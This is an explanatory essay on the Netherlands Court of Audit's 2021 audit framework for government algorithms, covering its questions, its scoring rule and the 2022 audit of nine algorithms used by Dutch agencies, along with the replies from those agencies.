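# The Netherlands Court of Audit's Audit Framework for Algorithms

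## Why the Court of Audit made a framework for algorithms

The audit framework for algorithms is a list of risks and audit questions for judging how government bodies use algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the spending and performance of Dutch central government, published it on 26 January 2021 as part of *Understanding algorithms*, a report to parliament on the algorithms that ministries and their agencies were using. The Court defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition covers both simple decision trees with a few if-then rules and models that have learned patterns from data.

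### The Court and its president

The Court of Audit (*Algemene Rekenkamer* in Dutch) has existed in its present form since 1814. In the slides *Onderzoeksprogrammering*, it describes itself as the external auditor of central government, with powers that rest on the Constitution. It is not a court of law. Every year it audits the ministries' annual reports. In a 2021 conference talk, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, Irrgang summarised that work as asking whether ministries spent public money according to the rules, whether they organised their affairs properly, and whether their policies worked. Algorithms can matter to all three questions. Irrgang gave the example of housing benefit, where algorithms play a part in a large flow of public money.

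The Court can investigate a bad algorithm, publish its findings and make recommendations, but it cannot ban anything, and a minister who disagrees with a recommendation does not have to follow it. In December 2020 the State Secretary for the Interior, who coordinated IT across the ministries, replied to the draft report by letter (Ministerie van BZK, 2021). The State Secretary recognised the conclusions and called the recommendations constructive, but wanted to weigh government-wide uniformity against the needs of individual ministries, and raised the issue of administrative burden. The Court could do little more than print a summary of the reply, respond in an afterword and promise to track progress.

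The framework is the work of the Court as an institution, headed by three board members who decide together. In the letter that sent the report to parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2021) said the report was adopted "by us" on 14 January 2021. Arno Visser, who was the Court's president and public voice, signed the letter with the Court's secretary.

Visser had studied literature, sat in parliament for the liberal VVD party and served as an alderman in the city of Almere, where his responsibilities included finance. He was president of the Court of Audit from 2015 to 31 December 2022, the departure date given in its report on that year. Pieter Duisenberg succeeded him and, with *Zo maak je van verantwoording afleggen een feestje* (2024), also took over Visser's habit of writing a New Year's essay for the weekly EW.

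Visser's writing from this period is more about citizens and information than about algorithms. In *Er is te veel, niet te weinig informatie*, published less than three weeks before the report, Visser (2021) argued that thirty years of parliamentary inquiries had repeatedly found the same faults, including unclear responsibility, rushed projects and ignored warnings. The information existed, but politicians did not read it. Visser wrote that the childcare benefits affair, which a parliamentary committee had just called an "unprecedented injustice", must not happen again. The essay also quotes a question the Court asked in 2016: where should a citizen with a question, a problem or a complaint go? In 2021 the Court asked much the same question about algorithms and recommended that the cabinet answer it.

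In a foreword to the Algemene Rekenkamer's report on 2021, Visser announced more audits from the perspective of citizens and businesses, and a more prominent place for IT and data management in the yearly audit. When Visser gave a lecture on digital citizenship in November 2021, Ivo Roefs, who chairs the foundation behind the lecture, introduced Visser as someone who argues for modern systems, well-trained staff and more reflection on what went wrong.

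### SyRI and the unease in parliament

The Court opened its report with the example of SyRI (System Risk Indication), which compared data files from central and local government organisations to detect tax fraud, social security fraud and breaches of labour law. Citizens' rights groups objected that it treated ordinary people as suspects without reason. Philip Alston, the UN rapporteur on poverty and human rights, wrote to the judges that SyRI seemed to target poorer groups and to discriminate against people with a minority background (DutchNews.nl, 2019).

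On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI infringed citizens' privacy to an unacceptable degree, and the government stopped using the system at once. The Netherlands Court of Audit's English texts are unreliable on this case. The English report attributes the ruling to "the Court of Justice", which a reader could take for the EU's court in Luxembourg. The Dutch original, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), uses only "de rechter" (the judge). In its news release, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) wrote that the judge had found SyRI discriminatory, although the report describes a ruling about privacy. The State Secretary objected that the example made SyRI look like a routine check when officials had used it only in a small number of joint projects.

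Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had been uneasy about algorithms for longer. In a 2018–2019 session debate, they considered a motion for an algorithm watchdog, and one speaker asked what a person's specific situation is worth once the government standardises everything. Discrimination and bias came up regularly. In mid-2020, a public argument over the Covid-19 notification app raised further questions about where data came from and whether anyone could verify how the software worked.

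The Netherlands Court of Audit announced its audit on 12 February 2020, a week after the SyRI ruling. The announcement, *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020), described this as the Court's first audit of the societal effects of algorithms and said the Court would develop an assessment framework from existing standards, for use inside and outside central government. The Court therefore planned the framework before it surveyed the ministries. The survey later provided evidence that the ministries needed one too, and some idea of what they lacked.

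### What the ministries reported

The survey consisted of a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. The Court limited it to algorithms already in use, and to predictive and prescriptive algorithms, which it expected to have more impact than descriptive and diagnostic ones. Predictive algorithms are used to answer the question "What's going to happen next?" and prescriptive ones "What needs to be done?" The Court's questionnaire, *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, distinguishes the two by their role in decisions. A predictive algorithm makes a prediction or calculates a probability, and a person still has a part in the final decision. A prescriptive algorithm determines the decision.

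Each ministry chose which algorithms to list, on a form with room for ten. An algorithm counted as important if it directly affected citizens, businesses or the ministry's flows of money. The Court did not check whether the lists were complete and did not claim to have covered everything.

The ministries listed 86 algorithms. Of these, 29 made decisions automatically and 57 did not. About 60% were predictive, and at most 10% were in the sophisticated category, which covers techniques such as deep learning, whose predictions are hard to trace to particular features of the data. Every ministry except General Affairs reported both types.

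The Court found learning algorithms but no "fully self-learning" ones, a term its report and news release use differently. In the report, the point is that a human always takes part in the algorithm's learning process. The news release describes fully self-learning algorithms as ones that "implement policy without human intervention", which concerns how they act rather than how they learn. A fixed decision tree, for example, can issue decisions without human intervention even though it does not learn.

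The numbers are rough. The figure of 86 is a count of entries on forms, and one entry from the education ministry, a "rule based" algorithm, stood for a whole list of schemes that its executive agency DUO carries out for citizens and educational institutions. The ministry classed another entry, a model for judging schools' results, as prescriptive, but inspectors could always depart from the outcome if they gave reasons, which seems closer to the Court's definition of predictive. The Court acknowledged some of these problems, noting that central government had no uniform definition or classification of algorithms and that the ministries had interpreted the request differently.

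The finding with the most direct consequences was that almost no ministry had a central list of the algorithms it used, and neither did the government's chief information officer. Staff often built algorithms out of their daily work, and senior officials had little view of the process. A minister who doesn't know that an algorithm exists cannot reduce its risks in time. Several ministries told the Court that its audit was their first step towards a realistic picture. The Court later surveyed AI systems separately for its *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, and according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024), organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks in almost half of the cases.

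The Court sorted the 2020 entries by purpose. Half of them automated routine administration or simple legislation. The Cultural Heritage Agency, for instance, used a decision tree for grants to private owners of listed houses. The education ministry gave an example of a rule in which an application for more than €70,000 stops at a certain step and a smaller one moves on automatically. The Court considered the risk of error low because the rules are simple and anyone can read them.

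About a quarter of the algorithms supported operations. The Directorate-General for Public Works and Water Management used one to locate objects in sonar images of the seabed. Here too the Court saw little risk, because an expert reviewed the analysis before judging whether a hydraulic engineering project could safely begin.

The remaining quarter predicted risks so that officials knew where to look. At the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, an algorithm sorted visa applications into those likely to succeed and those that were complex or high-risk, and an official then checked them. The Court was more concerned about these predictive algorithms because a risk profile may rest on assumptions that conflict with the law, hidden limitations in the data may lead to discrimination, and an official who is supposed to decide independently may rely on the algorithm's recommendation.

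The Court's claim that algorithms took automatic decisions only in simple administrative tasks with no effect on private citizens is questionable. Elsewhere in the report, it claimed only that there was no *substantial* impact. But the Court had asked the ministries for algorithms that do have a substantial impact, and its own example of one that takes automatic decisions determines whether a homeowner gets a grant. Irrgang put it better ten months later, when he told the conference that simple algorithms can have a substantial impact. He gave the example of a decision tree that calculates the amount and duration of a benefit payment.

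### From survey to framework

The Court also asked ministries how they kept their algorithms under control. The ministries mostly pointed to general standards: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's privacy law), the Government Information Security Baseline, and the IT management standards COBIT and ITIL. None of these was written for algorithms, each covers only part of the problem, and the ministries did not use them as a connected whole. Officials from only three ministries explicitly told the Court that they regarded ethics as an important component.

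Nearly all the officials who filled in the questionnaire wanted one government-wide set of guidelines, but officials at three ministries said generic standards would not work because the risks depend too much on what an algorithm is for. The Court replied that the risks had turned out to be "fairly generic" when it tried the framework on three algorithms, though three cases are limited evidence. The Court conceded that some questions would not apply to every algorithm and that context matters in judging the answers.

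In 2020, virtually every ministry was working on its own standards for algorithms, as were the large accounting firms and NOREA, the Dutch association of IT auditors. But the Netherlands Court of Audit found no framework that was both comprehensive and practical. It wanted one that brought all the relevant standards together and turned them into specific points to check, each with a risk and a question to answer. It set out to make this framework itself, and arranged it under five perspectives, from governance to ethics.

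People first had to agree on what the terms meant, because they were using the same words to mean different things. On 22 September 2020 the Court, with the Interior Ministry, the Ministry of Justice and Security and the Radiocommunications Agency, brought together about thirty experts from inside and outside government. Lawyers, technicians, policy staff, scientists and regulators discussed data-driven work, data quality, AI and algorithms, AI in government, and transparency. They asked what "explainable" means and to whom something should be explainable, and whether bias already existed when humans made all the decisions.

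The participants concluded that a single, uniform definition was unrealistic for many of these terms, and that they would get further by splitting each term into its parts and spelling those out. They wanted central government to set minimum requirements. They also noted that organisations often watch an algorithm less closely once an outside party manages it, and that nobody can fully guarantee that a model, or a person, is free of bias. The Court used the session to refine its draft.

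### Demystification and the black box

The Court called its broader aim "demystification". In slides for the November 2021 conference, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) recalled that algorithms were becoming a topic of public debate and that auditors worried about "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Irrgang also gave a more institutional reason. The Court must audit the government's primary processes, and when an algorithm takes over part of one, an auditor who cannot examine the algorithm can no longer audit the process.

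The Court countered the myths about algorithms by writing that they are not intelligent, have no consciousness or sense of reality, and are a means to an end. It also argued that an algorithm can be easier to check than a human official, because instructions set out its technology, its data and how it handles them, while human decision-making often lacks such instructions. This advantage depends on the choices people make during development. The Court argued that an algorithm does not become a black box if they give priority to explainability and accountability. Suppliers can still make an algorithm hard to check, because they often own the data and the mechanism and may not want to share them.

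The Court concluded that the algorithms were not black boxes "for us as an independent auditor", but it is less clear how broadly this conclusion applies. The Court wrote in the report's summary that it had been able to examine and assess all the algorithms it identified, but for most of them it had only the ministries' own descriptions and some interviews. Irrgang based the conclusion on the three algorithms that the Court had tested in detail, and even for those the auditors could not get everything they asked for. None of the three was self-learning, which the Court gave as one reason why they were relatively easy to explain.

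## What the framework asks

The Court printed the framework as a table in an appendix to the 2021 report and released it as a spreadsheet, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021). Before turning to the table, an auditor answers seven general questions:

1. What is the name of the algorithm, or of the system it belongs to?
2. In which work process, and for which product or service, does the organisation use it?
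3. Does it use personal data?
4. Does it learn, meaning that it improves over time by using data or experience?
5. Does it support people's decisions, or does it act automatically without them?
6. What technology and software does it use?
7. What data and data sources does it use?

According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the answers give auditors a general picture of the algorithm and its context, which they use to select questions from the table. For example, if an algorithm uses no personal data, most of the privacy questions do not apply. But the Court published no key linking each answer to particular questions, so auditors have to work out the selection themselves. None of the seven questions is about how badly a mistake could hurt someone, which is odd because the Court wrote that the degree of risk depends on the algorithm's sophistication and its impact on citizens. Auditors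 have to infer the impact from the description of the work process.

The English table contains 63 pairs of risks and questions: 8 on governance and accountability, 24 on model and data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT general controls. They cover fewer than 63 separate issues because several come up more than once, such as the algorithm's purpose (three times) and data minimisation (twice). Auditors cannot grade an algorithm by counting "yes" answers, because a "yes" sometimes indicates a problem, such as ordinary users having access to the underlying database.

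### Governance and accountability

The Court based this group on the IT management standard COBIT. The questions are about who is in charge of the algorithm and what they have agreed.

The auditor checks whether the algorithm has a clearly defined purpose, since nobody can manage or account for an algorithm without one. The auditor also checks whether the organisation assesses the risks regularly and documents the result. *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court's report on nine algorithms, explains that one assessment at the start is not enough because the balance between benefits and risks can change over time. Roles and responsibilities must also be assigned in practice as well as on paper.

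If an outside party built or runs part of the algorithm, the auditor asks whether the organisation has documented its agreements with that party. The Netherlands Court of Audit worries that external experts will develop the algorithm and then leave with their knowledge, so that nobody left can maintain or control it. The Court also wants contracts to settle who is liable. A minister remains responsible for outsourced work, so a ministry cannot refer all the auditor's questions to the supplier.

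### Model and data

According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article by four of the Court's staff, this is the largest group and was the hardest to develop, because most of the innovation in algorithms falls within it. The Court could adapt existing standards for governance, privacy and IT, but for models it drew on the scientific literature and the everyday practice of machine learning. The reading list in the Court's *Bronnen* ("sources") also includes the UK National Audit Office's framework for reviewing models.

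Some of the questions apply to any algorithm. For example, the auditor asks which checks the organisation uses to compare input with output. If 10,000 applications go in and 9,990 decisions come out, ten applications have been lost. The Court of Audit warned that organisations processing large volumes often assume, sometimes wrongly, that everything is fine when there are no error messages. The auditor also asks whether the organisation updates the model when the law changes, because a decision tree that uses last year's income limits will give wrong answers even if it runs smoothly.

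Other questions apply only to models that learn from examples. One is whether the developers processed their training, validation and test data separately. Developers use the training data to fit the model, the validation data to choose between versions of it, and the test data to see how well the final version handles new cases. A model can "overfit", meaning it picks up accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. If the developers test it on those same training examples, it will still score well. A lack of separation therefore mostly hides overfitting, although the Court wrote that it leads to overfitting.

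The auditor also looks for "target leakage", in which the model's inputs include the outcome it is supposed to predict, or something that becomes known only afterwards. For example, a model meant to predict which benefit applications contain errors might use the amount that the agency later reclaimed. It would look almost perfect on old files, where that amount shows which applications had errors, but it would be of little use on new applications, because nothing has been reclaimed yet.

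The framework asks two questions about bias, one about the model and one about the data. Bias can come from the model if its designers use ethnicity as a variable, or something that may reveal ethnicity. The Court's examples of the latter are low literacy and mosque attendance. Bias in the data can arise without any such variable. In the Court's example, investigators used to pursue cohabitation fraud (claiming benefits as if living alone) more intensively than other kinds. An algorithm trained on their records will be better at predicting this kind of fraud because the records contain more of it. If mostly women commit it, the algorithm will send more inspectors to women, and the inspectors will then find more violations by women.

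The Court noted that developers who cannot prevent bias can still detect it by comparing the algorithm's outcomes for different groups, and then correct for it.

In the English version, the risk listed beside the question about performance indicators is "The prediction meets the requisite standard", which is not a risk. The Dutch table in the 2022 report lists the opposite, that the quality of the prediction is not in order.

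### Privacy

The main source for this group is the GDPR. The auditor asks whether the organisation records its use of personal data in a register, whether it has carried out a DPIA where one applies, and whether it collects more data than it needs. Several questions concern whether the algorithm's logic and consequences are clear to the people whose data is used.

Two of the questions are whether the law permits automated decisions and whether people can opt out of them. The State Secretary for the Interior explained the law in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of written answers to members of parliament. The GDPR prohibits decisions without meaningful human involvement if they have legal effects for someone or significantly affect them in another way. One exception, in Dutch law, allows such decisions when they are not based on profiling and are necessary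 for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. It is meant for simple decisions made in large numbers, where officials have very little discretion, such as speed camera fines.

This group also contains the framework's most direct question about discrimination, which is whether the data and the model lead to a violation of Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution or Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

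### IT general controls

The auditor asks whether the organisation keeps logs, whether it withdraws access rights when employees leave or change jobs, and whether it can restore the algorithm from a back-up. The Court took these and similar questions mainly from ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security, and from the Government Information Security Baseline, the Dutch rules based on it. Most of the questions would suit any IT system.

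Segregation of duties means that no one person holds roles that should check each other. An employee who can both rewrite the code that calculates a pension and approve the change could alter people's payments without anyone noticing. The auditor therefore asks whether the organisation prevents users from combining conflicting roles, and whether someone tests and approves changes to the algorithm's code. The auditor also asks whether different people request, authorise and carry out changes to access rights, since otherwise employees could give themselves a conflicting role.

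### Ethics as a set of labels

Ethics is the fifth perspective, but it has no questions or score of its own. The Court took most of the seven ethical principles from two European Commission documents, the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and a white paper on AI (2020), and arranged them under four headings. It then put the principles' numbers next to questions in the other four perspectives. In the English table, 51 of the 63 questions have at least one number.

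| Heading | Principle | Questions with this number |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | 1.1 People can check the algorithm's decisions | 1 |
| Preventing damage | 2.1 The algorithm is safe and does what it should | 8 |
| Preventing damage | 2.2 Privacy and data are protected | 28 |
| Fairness | 3.1 The algorithm takes account of diversity and does not discriminate | 4 |
| Fairness | 3.2 Developers considered the impact on society and the environment | 2 |
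| Explainability and transparency | 4.1 The organisation can explain the procedures it followed | 7 |
| Explainability and transparency | 4.2 The organisation can explain how the algorithm works | 8 |

Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues explained that people often discuss unethical algorithms in theoretical terms, and that the Court wanted to link the principles to concrete risks. This helps auditors, because "fairness" is hard to audit, but an auditor can check whether a ministry has results from a test for bias.

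The labels are uneven, however, and some are surprising. The direct question about discrimination has the number for privacy rather than fairness. So does the question of whether people can opt out of automated decisions, which is surely about human autonomy. The question of whether the organisation has published its model has no number, although the risk next to it is a lack of transparency. The principle about society and the environment appears only beside the two questions on bias, and none of the 63 questions is about the environment.

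Users can filter the spreadsheet by principle. If its labels match those in the printed table, filtering for non-discrimination will return four questions but omit the one that explicitly mentions discrimination. Ethics also has no score of its own, so an algorithm's ethical weaknesses can be scattered across the other groups, and a reader of the results may not connect them.

### Two algorithms on the same list

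Two cases from the 2022 report, the decision tree for housing benefit and the software that checks passport photos, make the general questions easier to understand. The Court classed the photo software as complex image recognition and did not describe it as a learning algorithm, but for illustration we will assume that its makers trained it on photos that officials had already accepted or rejected.

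| General question | Housing benefit | Photo check (learning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Work process | Deciding who gets benefit and how much | Judging photos for identity documents |
| Personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | No | Yes |
| Role | Decides automatically if an application meets all conditions | Advises an official |
| Technology | Decision rules taken from legislation | Image recognition |
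| Data | The application and information from other organisations | Applicants' photos, and past photos for training |

Four questions clearly do not apply to the decision tree because nobody trained it. They cover hyperparameters (the settings that steer the learning process), the choice of training and test data, the separation of those data, and target leakage. The question about outsourcing agreements does not apply either, because the benefits office had not outsourced the algorithm. An auditor could also argue for dropping the questions on representative data and on the quality of predictions.

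The auditor still has to check whether the rules match current law, whether every application leads to a decision, and whether the law permits the decisions made automatically. The questions on bias also apply, but a suspicious variable may have a good explanation. For example, the Court of Audit pointed out that the rules for housing benefit take nationality into account because an applicant must be Dutch or have a residence permit.

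All the questions about training apply to the photo check. According to the State Secretary's answers in the Tweede Kamer document, the software judges whether the head is centred and the right size, and whether the eyes are level, partly by using contrasts between pixels. The State Secretary described these as features that do not depend on the person. An auditor using the framework would still ask whether the training photos included enough people of different ages and skin tones, and whether the software rejects some groups more often than others.

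Only two questions clearly do not apply to the photo check: whether automated decisions comply with the law, and whether people can opt out of them. This is because an official makes the decision. The first is also the only question in the framework labelled with the number for the principle of human control. Without it, an audit of the photo check, or of any other algorithm that only gives advice, does not cover that principle.

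None of the framework's 63 questions is about how often officials depart from an algorithm's recommendation. This seems to be a gap, because the Court had warned that officials may rely on those recommendations. The information may be available, since the system stores officials' reasons when they accept a photo that the software advised them to reject.

The exercise also suggests that the general questions rule out few of the 63 questions. By this reading, at least 56 apply to the decision tree and 61 to the photo check. The two cases differ mainly in which questions matter most.

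### Can one list fit every algorithm?

Officials at three ministries objected to generic standards, and the Court replied that the risks in its three test cases were fairly generic. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues wrote that the three algorithms were quite different and that the Court could assess the risks of all of them. Both replies address risks rather than standards, and two algorithms that share a risk can still need different measures against it.

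The auditor asks whether an algorithm is explainable, but limited explanation can be a weakness or a sensible precaution, depending on the case. For a citizen who has lost a benefit, more explanation is usually better. However, one of the agencies in the 2020 test had deliberately designed its algorithm to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that its assessors would investigate for themselves instead of copying the computer's conclusion. The Netherlands Court of Audit accepted that too much explanation can influence decision-makers, and that transparency may help people commit fraud.

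The list was later criticised as too heavy for simple tools. One of the nine algorithms in the 2022 report helps migration organisations check whether a foreign national is already registered, by returning a percentage that shows how well the details match. In the Tweede Kamer document, the government replied that it was unclear why the Court had treated this simple search algorithm as high-risk or high-impact, or how bias could come into it. The objection about bias is not very convincing, and the generic question was useful here because it covered a possible problem that the tool's owner had dismissed. If the tool compares names, it may work less well for those with several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a false match could cause someone serious trouble.

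Members of parliament asked whether a technically complex algorithm could satisfy the framework at all. The State Secretary expected that it could but gave no example, and planned to discuss the matter with the Court.

The Court's list can probably fit every algorithm because it contains only questions and leaves the required standard open. The auditor looks for "sufficient" expertise, "regular" monitoring and passwords of "adequate" quality, but the table sets no thresholds. This makes the framework flexible, but two auditors could ask the same question, get the same answer and disagree about whether it is good enough. The Court did not consider the list final. It recommended that each ministry's chief information officer turn it into practical requirements for designing algorithms, and it told the State Secretary that more uniformity would leave room for solutions tailored to each ministry.

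### Does deleting data prevent a check on fairness?

In the 2020 test, the Netherlands Court of Audit found an algorithm whose owner did not store the data, in order to comply with privacy law. An external company had checked the data beforehand, but the Court's auditors could not check them after the algorithm had run. The Court concluded that the algorithm complied with privacy law, but could not establish whether it met the ethical principles. The Court added that legislation is sometimes inconsistent with ethical standards, and that independent auditors would like privacy law to be amended for complex algorithms.

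The problem is real, but one case is weak evidence for changing the law. The GDPR sets no general deadline for deleting personal data. Organisations may keep it for as long as a legitimate purpose requires, so the retention period depends largely on the purposes they have defined and can justify. Retention can vary widely within one process, as the photo check shows. The State Secretary wrote in the Tweede Kamer document that the machine at the application desk keeps biometric data for at most 10 days after a completed application, while connected systems keep the photo for 16 years. An auditor could therefore examine those photos long after the decision.

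An organisation can also test for bias before it deletes the data, by comparing outcomes for different groups and keeping the totals without the names. In 2022, the Court recommended that checks of this kind take place during both the design and use of an algorithm.

Keeping data for longer would not always help, because the organisation may never have collected the necessary facts. To find out whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs some information about ethnicity. The GDPR gives such information extra protection, and data minimisation discourages organisations from collecting it. Under the framework, the auditor asks twice whether the organisation has minimised its data but never whether it has kept enough for someone else to check the outcomes. The question about logs comes closest, but a log of how the algorithm operated need not include the data about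 the people it assessed.

Saved totals are a partial solution, because an auditor a year later can examine the organisation's own comparison but cannot recalculate it from the original cases or look for a bias that nobody measured at the time.

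## How answers become a verdict, and what twelve algorithms showed

### The 2020 trial

In 2020 the Netherlands Court of Audit tried its questions on three algorithms in daily use, which it did not name. One was a decision tree that recommended which applications from citizens needed a check or an extra check. Another detected non-standard objects and generated information for inspectors and regulators. The third used facial recognition to control entry to a site or building. The Court chose them because they used different techniques and had a substantial impact on citizens and businesses.

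The Court wanted to test whether the framework was usable and improve it, so it gave no verdict on any of the three algorithms and reported its findings in general terms. The algorithms more or less met the privacy requirements. Their documentation varied more. One owner had records going back several years, while another's documents didn't make the algorithm's basic principles clear. Privacy experts and programmers had taken part in development, but lawyers and policy advisers often had not.

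The results on IT general controls were the weakest. Two of the three owners could not prove that they had the risks under control. An outside company managed one of their algorithms, and a shared service organisation within government managed the other. Officials assumed that these managers had proper controls in place but did not know, so the responsible ministries couldn't tell whether the algorithms were secure.

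In Ministerie van BZK's *Conceptrapport 'Aandacht voor algoritmes'* (2020), the State Secretary for the Interior, Raymond Knops, objected that the Court had generalised from three algorithms and so gave too little credit to good work elsewhere in government. This is a fair point. The Court replied that the framework covered risks common to all sorts of algorithms, which defended its questions but not its generalisation. In its next audit, the Court named every algorithm and gave each a verdict.

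### The scoring rule

The Algemene Rekenkamer explained in its 2022 report how auditors get from answers to a verdict:

1. They rate each control as effective, partly effective or not effective.
2. They rate the residual risk as low, medium or high. If a control is not effective, the risk is high by default, but they can lower it to medium or low because of the context or other measures.
3. They decide whether the algorithm complies with the framework. If the residual risk is high on even one key element, it does not fully comply.

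The report's summary figure has twelve key elements:

| Perspective | Key elements |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Tasks and responsibilities; risk assessments; governance of outsourcing; monitoring |
| Model and data | Bias in the model; bias in the data |
| Privacy | DPIA; data minimisation; privacy policy |
| IT general controls | Access management; change management, including logging; back-up and recovery |

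Suppose an agency cannot show that it can restore its algorithm from a back-up. The control is not effective, so the residual risk starts at high. If staff could easily do the work by hand for a week, the auditors might lower the risk to medium, and the algorithm could still pass. If they leave it at high, the algorithm fails, even if the risk on the other eleven elements is low.

The second step therefore gives auditors a lot of discretion. The Court did not publish criteria for how much a given context should lower a risk, or specify the starting risk level when a control is partly effective.

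The summary figure uses one colour for both medium and high risk, which makes the verdicts harder to follow. Only a high risk makes an algorithm fail, so readers cannot see which elements caused a failure. Members of parliament took the figure to mean that the police algorithm met none of the framework's requirements. But in the government's answers of October 2022, published by the Tweede Kamer, the justice minister pointed out that the Court had rated the police's measures as fully effective 23 times. Both statements can be true because the minister counted ratings in the full list of questions that the Court had completed for the police, while the figure shows only twelve elements.

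### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Court published its audit of nine algorithms on 18 May 2022. It looked for algorithms that had a large impact on citizens or businesses, and for those it thought were most likely to be used improperly. It also wanted a mix of techniques and policy areas. Because the Court selected by risk, the share that failed can't be used to estimate the failure rate across government. The Court warned against drawing general conclusions even about the organisations it had audited.

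Each organisation explained how it had reduced each risk and supplied documents as evidence. The auditors also held interviews. At least two people assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed the ratings and checked them for consistency. The organisations could then comment and send more documents before the Court finalised its ratings.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Type | Complies? | Main shortcomings |
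|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Yes | – |
| Judicial collection agency (CJIB) | Adds names and addresses to traffic fines | Data exchange | Yes | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible problems with welfare payments | Data exchange | Yes | – |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) | Assesses applications for help with fixed costs during the pandemic | Risk model | No | IT controls |
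| Benefits office | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Assesses applications for the state pension | Decision tree | No | IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | No | Outsourcing, bias checks, IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | No | Outsourcing, DPIA, bias checks, IT controls |
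| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learning model | No | DPIA, excess data, bias checks, IT controls |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The two complex algorithms, one for photos and one for crime, both failed, although neither makes decisions automatically.

The enterprise agency, the benefits office and the Social Insurance Bank failed mainly on IT controls. They could not sufficiently show that only the staff who needed access had it, or that only authorised people could change the algorithm. The rule is so strict that the enterprise agency failed even though, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the Court had rated it as fully effective on both governance and model and data.

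Yet the Algemene Rekenkamer also wrote that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications. This gap arguably matters more to a struggling business than poorly documented access rights, but it does not seem to have affected the agency's rating on model and data.

The algorithms did better on privacy. Seven of the nine, or the processes they belonged to, had a DPIA; the photo check and the police system did not. Only the police had collected more data than necessary, including nationality data that they did not use in the calculations.

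Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and they did not routinely have the expertise to do so. Six used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or proxies for it. The Social Insurance Bank, like the benefits office, needed such information to apply the law, because a state pension depends on how many years someone has lived or worked in the Netherlands. In the remaining case, the photo check, the organisation did not know which variables the software used.

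### Passport photos and traffic fines

The Court did not publish its rating of each control for the photo check, but its findings show roughly how the rule led to a fail. The identity data office had outsourced the software's development and management under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office therefore could not verify that the software still did what it was meant to do, and the Court said the algorithm had become a black box for its own user.

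An auditor would rate the control for outsourcing as not effective, so the residual risk would be high. The office also had no DPIA and could not show that the supplier's IT controls worked. Because it did not know the variables, it could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of certain nationalities more often.

The auditors could then have lowered these risk ratings because an official makes the final decision and can overrule the software, and a rejected applicant can usually have another photo taken. The overall verdict shows that they left the risk at high on at least one key element. They did not need evidence that the software had treated anyone unfairly.

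The collection agency's algorithm for traffic fines also relies on another organisation. It sends a number plate to the vehicle authority, which returns the registered holder's name and address. But the agency had a written agreement with the authority on the quality of the service, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. Its IT controls were also in order, so the algorithm passed.

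Good management explains only part of this contrast. Looking up an address is much easier to specify and check than judging a photo. If a fine goes to the wrong person, that person is likely to complain, whereas someone whose photo is rejected may blame the photographer. The identity data office told the ministry that it had received no complaints about the photo algorithm. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm worked equally well for everyone.

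### The replies

The new State Secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, called the verdict firm. She asked the ministries to have their chief information officers and privacy officers investigate whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed the shortcomings. She concluded from their assessments that the risks were sufficiently under control for now. The Court welcomed this intervention, but the assessments were not an independent second audit, because they came from the ministries and organisations responsible for the algorithms.

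Some of the organisations had already made changes. The identity data office had carried out a DPIA and set requirements for its supplier. It accepted the findings on its controls, but said the Court was wrong to report that the office had no public privacy policy.

Others disputed what should count as proof. According to Ministerie van BZK, the benefits office argued that its general systems for access, changes and back-ups also protected the housing benefit algorithm, because the algorithm ran in the same IT environment. The Social Insurance Bank said the framework was aimed mainly at self-learning algorithms and AI, while its own algorithm was a simple set of rules that it controlled differently.

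The Court's position on general controls is not entirely clear. It wrote that an organisation could satisfy it by showing that controls applied to the environment around an algorithm, but it also recommended controls specific to the algorithm. The benefits office has a reasonable argument if it can show that its general controls cover the code and data. The Social Insurance Bank's argument is weaker, because someone with unauthorised access can alter a simple pension rule as easily as a complex model.

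The migration directorate replied that the risks to citizens were acceptable. It said that without the search tool, its partners could search only for exact matches and might register the same person twice. The police called the report useful but rejected the suggestion that their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was high-risk. They argued that the system makes predictions about areas, not individuals, and that the Court should have applied the Police Data Act instead of the GDPR.

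The justice minister supported this legal objection in written answers from November 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The minister wrote that the two laws exclude each other, so nobody can test police data processing against the GDPR. The Police Data Act also requires an impact assessment under certain conditions, but the police had concluded that CAS did not meet them. The minister could not predict whether an audit under the correct law would have reached a different result.

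The Court answered the objections together in its afterword. It wrote that the framework's requirements came from existing standards, guidelines and laws, and so were not arbitrary. It called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to address the risks.

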